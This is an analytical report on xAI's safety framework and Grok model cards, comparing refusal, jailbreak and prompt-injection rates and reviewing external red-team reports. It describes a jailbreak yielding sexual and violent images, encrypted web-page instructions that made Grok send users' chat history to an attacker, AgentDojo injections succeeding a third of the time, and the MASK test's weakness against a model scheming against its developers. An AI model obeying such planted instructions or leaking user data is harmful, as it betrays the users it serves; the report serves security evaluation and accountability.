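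xAI published its Risk Management Framework at the same time as the card. It replaced a draft from February 2025, in which the company had promised an update within three months. The update took six. The draft had given example scores on capability tests, but xAI dropped them from the final version. The two thresholds that remained were for misuse, where Grok had to answer fewer than one in 20 "restricted queries", and for loss of control, where it had to lie on fewer than half the questions in MASK, the honesty test.

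The AI Lab Watch blogger considered the framework deeply unserious. The blogger's main objection on misuse was that xAI did not say whether the one-in-20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks. The blogger wanted xAI to have skilled people attack the safeguards, publish the findings and plan for new attacks.

The MASK threshold drew harsher criticism. In a typical question, the model plays a marketing assistant and fails if it misleads a customer. A model can therefore fail by playing its assigned role, while one secretly working against its developers could easily pass. Someone in the discussion doubted that a model would believe such a scene was real. The blogger partly agreed but thought the larger problem was that lying under pressure has almost nothing to do with whether an AI would try to escape human control.

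xAI soon broke its own rule. About a week after publishing the framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which gave dishonest answers 71.9% of the time, well above the limit. The company argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those may be reasonable arguments for releasing it, but the framework made no exception for either case. A company that waives its limit as soon as a model exceeds it does not really have a limit.

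The blogger also rejected xAI's claim that its security could stop a determined criminal group from stealing its models. This matters for the safeguards because a thief can remove a stolen model's refusal training and run it without filters. On the day of publication, news broke that xAI had accidentally exposed hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations, and the following week Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's code. Neither incident proves that an outsider could steal a model, but both make xAI's unsupported claim harder to accept.

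xAI later changed some of the things its critics had attacked, though it did not describe the changes in its cards as a reply. Grok 4.1 scored 49% on MASK in its reasoning mode, just inside the limit. For Grok 4.5, the company corrected the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying, and the rate was 0.67%. It also began to treat the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The new grading answers the complaint about role-play, but giving up the pass mark leaves less to hold the company to.

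### Better at refusing in chat, worse as an agent

The model cards show how Grok's scores changed on xAI's own tests. In the table, lower scores are better. AgentDojo, the test in the last row, puts malicious instructions in the tools and data that an agent uses and measures how often the agent follows them.

| xAI's test | Grok 4 (API) | Grok 4.1, reasoning | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
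| Plain harmful requests answered | 0%, English only | 7% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.93% |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0.73%, all attacks | 0.04%, standard attacks |
| Harmful agent tasks (AgentHarm) | 14% | 14% | 30% | not reported | not reported |
| Prompt injections that worked (AgentDojo) | 2% | 5% | 33% | not reported | not reported |

Grok 4.1 answered 7% of plain harmful requests, in the first result to include all six languages. Without reasoning, it answered 5%. If it still refused nearly everything in English, it must have answered about 8% of the requests in the other languages (7% × 6 ÷ 5). Weaker safeguards probably explain some of the increase, because the Qatar researchers and xAI's own audit also found Grok 4.1 more likely than Grok 4 to help with harmful requests.

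Strangely, Grok 4.1 seems to have been safer under attack, with a rate of 2%. The likely reason is that the jailbreak test counted only requests that Grok "previously would have refused". The requests it already answered would then be left out, and an attacker who tried each request both ways would succeed with about

7% + 2% × 93% ≈ 9%

of them. Anyone who reads the 2% as Grok 4.1's overall failure rate under attack is therefore likely to underestimate it.

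The Grok 4.1 card is also the only one with error rates for the input filter alone. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology and none for restricted chemistry. When xAI disguised the requests, the filter missed 20% of those for biology and 12% of those for chemistry. For the filter and model together to answer fewer than one in 20 disguised biology requests, the model would have had to refuse more than three-quarters of those the filter missed. It probably did, judging by the 2% jailbreak rate, but xAI did not publish the combined figure.

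FAR.AI later found much bigger gaps in the filters on the API. In July 2026, the filters let through nearly a fifth of its plain biological requests to Grok 4.5 and about three-fifths of the chemical ones. The filters did not necessarily get worse, because FAR.AI used different requests and Grok 4.1's card covered the consumer apps. But the difference in results suggests that xAI's error rates depended heavily on its choice of test questions.

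For Grok 4.20, xAI changed the training to teach the model to reason about the refusal policy and, in some domains, to aim for a safe but useful answer where possible instead of a flat refusal. OpenAI researchers had already published both ideas. The answer rate on the same set of plain requests fell to 0.00, apparently in all six languages this time. This is good evidence that the training worked for requests with a clear criminal purpose.

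Grok 4.20 did much worse when it had tools. It completed 30% of AgentHarm's malicious tasks, about twice as many as Grok 4, and prompt injections succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. The refusal tests used single chat messages, and what Grok learned about refusing in chat may not have carried over to multi-step tasks. A model that follows instructions more closely may also be more likely to obey hostile ones in a document. xAI blamed better instruction-following for Grok 4.20's weakness to malicious system prompts, but did not explain why prompt injections succeeded more often.

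These figures may overstate the decline. Grok 4 achieved its low rate with protective instructions in the system prompt, and xAI did not specify whether Grok 4.20 had the same protection in the AgentDojo test. xAI's own audit found only a slight rise in Grok's cooperation with misuse when it acts as an agent. Even so, a prompt injection rate of one in three is a serious problem for a product that reads web pages for its users.

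xAI hardly discussed it. It wrote that its safety training could "greatly improve" robustness, and that Grok refused most AgentHarm requests but that it would keep exploring measures such as real-time monitoring. Both comments had appeared almost word for word in the Grok 4.1 card, before the two rates rose. The company also repeated that its filter stopped nearly all direct requests about restricted chemistry and biology, this time without giving any figures. It concluded that Grok 4.20 did not pose significantly more risk than earlier models.

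xAI did let outsiders test an early version of Grok 4.20. They looked for gaps in its refusals, mainly on catastrophic risks, and checked whether it deceived or schemed against its developers. This was the kind of testing that the company's critics had asked for, but xAI did not name the testers or publish their results. It had been similarly vague about Grok 4. When it removed the UK AI Security Institute's name from that card, it kept the claim that "third-party testing" had found Grok's hacking ability to be below that of a human professional, and left the card's date unchanged.

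### The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

Axios reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, and its model card is dated 14 July. In *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, Park (2026) criticised the company for releasing the model without a card. The delay was much shorter than the 42 days for Grok 4, but Pliny's jailbreak became public before SpaceXAI had published any safety results. Grok 4.6 and its card are both dated 12 August.

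According to SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 complied with 1.1% of plain requests that it should have refused. Grok 4.20's rate was 0.00, but Grok 4.5 did not necessarily do worse, because the new test set included requests with a hidden purpose. The 1.1% is also roughly in line with the figure of about 4% from FAR.AI, which counted a request as answered if any of ten tries succeeded.

The company also reported that Grok 4.5, with all its safeguards on, refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests. Customers may not have had all of those safeguards. SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.5 "may be" given extra filters, whereas it had said that both versions of Grok 4 had them. The reported refusal rates may not hold for anyone using Grok 4.5 without the filters.

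Some of Grok 4.6's apparent eighteenfold improvement over Grok 4.5 in resisting jailbreaks may come from SpaceXAI reporting the harder attacks separately. The company says 0.04% of "standard jailbreaks" succeeded against Grok 4.6, compared with 0.73% for Grok 4.5. The 0.73% figure covers a mixture of single-message and multi-turn attacks, including some in the system message. For Grok 4.6, the company reported longer attacks separately, and 1.0% of those succeeded. It gave no corresponding figure for Grok 4.5.

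On StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden requests, Grok 4.6 complied 3.9% of the time, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5. If SpaceXAI ran each of the set's 313 requests about once, the difference is only seven or eight answers, which could be chance. Grok 4.6's failure rate on self-harm also rose, from 0.50% to 0.84%. The company still said Grok 4.6 generally refused more reliably than its predecessor, which is true of its results on ordinary harmful requests and on biological and chemical weapons.

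SpaceXAI's results differ most from an outsider's on hacking. On SpaceXAI's own test, HackerBench, Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of the requests that the company thought a model should refuse, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 25.0% for GPT-5.5. The card for Grok 4.6 lists 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In FAR.AI's tests, attackers could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 for hacking, but no attack worked reliably on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

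HackerBench and FAR.AI's tests measure different things. HackerBench includes dual-use requests, which can serve defenders as well as attackers, and Anthropic and OpenAI may allow some of these on purpose. SpaceXAI first called the measure "Harmful Compliance", then renamed it "Harmful/Dual-Use Compliance" in its 20 July revision. A model that helps with some dual-use work but resists jailbreaks could easily score worse than Grok on HackerBench and better in FAR.AI's tests.

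Neither card includes AgentHarm or AgentDojo, the two tests on which Grok 4.20 had done badly. HackerBench and the "long-horizon" attacks test for some of the same misuse as AgentHarm, but SpaceXAI published no replacement for AgentDojo, which tests resistance to prompt injection. That omission is hard to justify because the company sells Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 mainly as agents that write code and work in office documents. They will routinely read files written by other people, any of which could contain hostile instructions.

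The company did become more open about corrections. Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, it issued a revision that listed the changes, including corrected results for HackerBench, self-harm and honesty. It had been less clear about Grok 4.5. In the original card, it wrote that it had tested the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry with safeguards on. In the revised card, it gave the same scores but wrote that the safeguards had been off. One of these descriptions must be wrong, and readers need to know which, because refusals could have lowered the scores and made the model look less capable.

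### The unanswered reports of 2026

In July 2026 the security company Mindgard reported a jailbreak that made Grok produce sexual and violent images. Peter Garraghan, its founder, said attackers could adapt the method to make fake images of real people. SpaceXAI did not reply to a request for comment, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). A video showed the jailbreak still working for Mindgard's researchers that weekend, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it. Mindgard said the attack could take several attempts, so Grok's refusals are only weak evidence of a fix.

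FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* on 29 July, two weeks before Grok 4.6 came out. SpaceXAI did not mention FAR.AI's findings in the safety sections of the Grok 4.6 card or publish a comparable count of reusable jailbreaks. It listed "cyber-specific safeguards", but these were probably not a response to FAR.AI, because the Grok 4.5 card had already listed similar controls. FAR.AI had seen no sign of those controls on the API.

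The clearest case of xAI not responding involves Adversa AI, which had jailbroken Grok 3 in 2025. In June 2026 Adversa found a way to hide hostile instructions from Grok's safeguards by encrypting them on a web page. If a user asked Grok to read the page, Grok could send the user's chat history and other private data to the attacker without asking for confirmation or showing a warning. Adversa told xAI on 3 June and tried again on 4 and 10 August, but received no response, according to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026). The attack still worked on 20 August, when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared.

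By then xAI had known about the flaw for 11 weeks. Many security researchers give a company 90 days before they publish, so Adversa published a little early, though xAI could have replied and asked for more time. As Ars Technica points out, language models cannot reliably separate a user's instructions from text in a web page, and developers can only add barriers around that weakness. But even without solving that problem, xAI could still make Grok ask permission before it sent private data to an unfamiliar address.

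For comparison, Adversa used a related method to get forbidden content from Gemini but could not report it, because Google's programme for security flaws does not accept jailbreaks. The attack had nevertheless become less successful against Gemini by August. SecurityWeek reported that Adversa did not know whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model or done both.

### What xAI fixed and what it left open

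The table covers reports in which individual testers or companies described a specific weakness. A blank reply entry means the tester did not describe any contact with xAI.

| Report | Reply from xAI | Change in Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, 2024: prompt injection and data leaks | Weeks of questions, then closed as "Informational" | No fix announced |
| Ekenstam, February 2025: chemical weapons | "Very responsive" | Refused the original requests; some workarounds remained |
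| Eleventh Hour, July 2025: weapons, drugs and suicide | A brief conversation | New filters, which stopped none of the tester's methods |
| AI Lab Watch, August 2025: nerve agent | — | Refused the request within about a week |
| Mindgard, July 2026: sexual and violent images | No comment to Axios | Unclear |
| Adversa, June 2026: theft of user data | No response to three approaches | Attack still worked on 20 August |

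xAI made visible changes after the three reports about dangerous instructions, and two of them stopped the exact requests that the testers had used. It announced no fix for either report about stolen data. Blocking a known request is much easier than changing how an agent handles web pages, so difficulty explains part of this. It doesn't explain why xAI failed to answer Adversa at all, particularly after its own tests of Grok 4.20 had shown that prompt injection succeeded a third of the time.

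Six reports are too few to establish how xAI usually behaves, and they are not a random sample. Researchers have more reason to publish when a company ignores them, and a flaw that xAI fixed quietly might never have become public. These reports may therefore make xAI look less responsive than it was.
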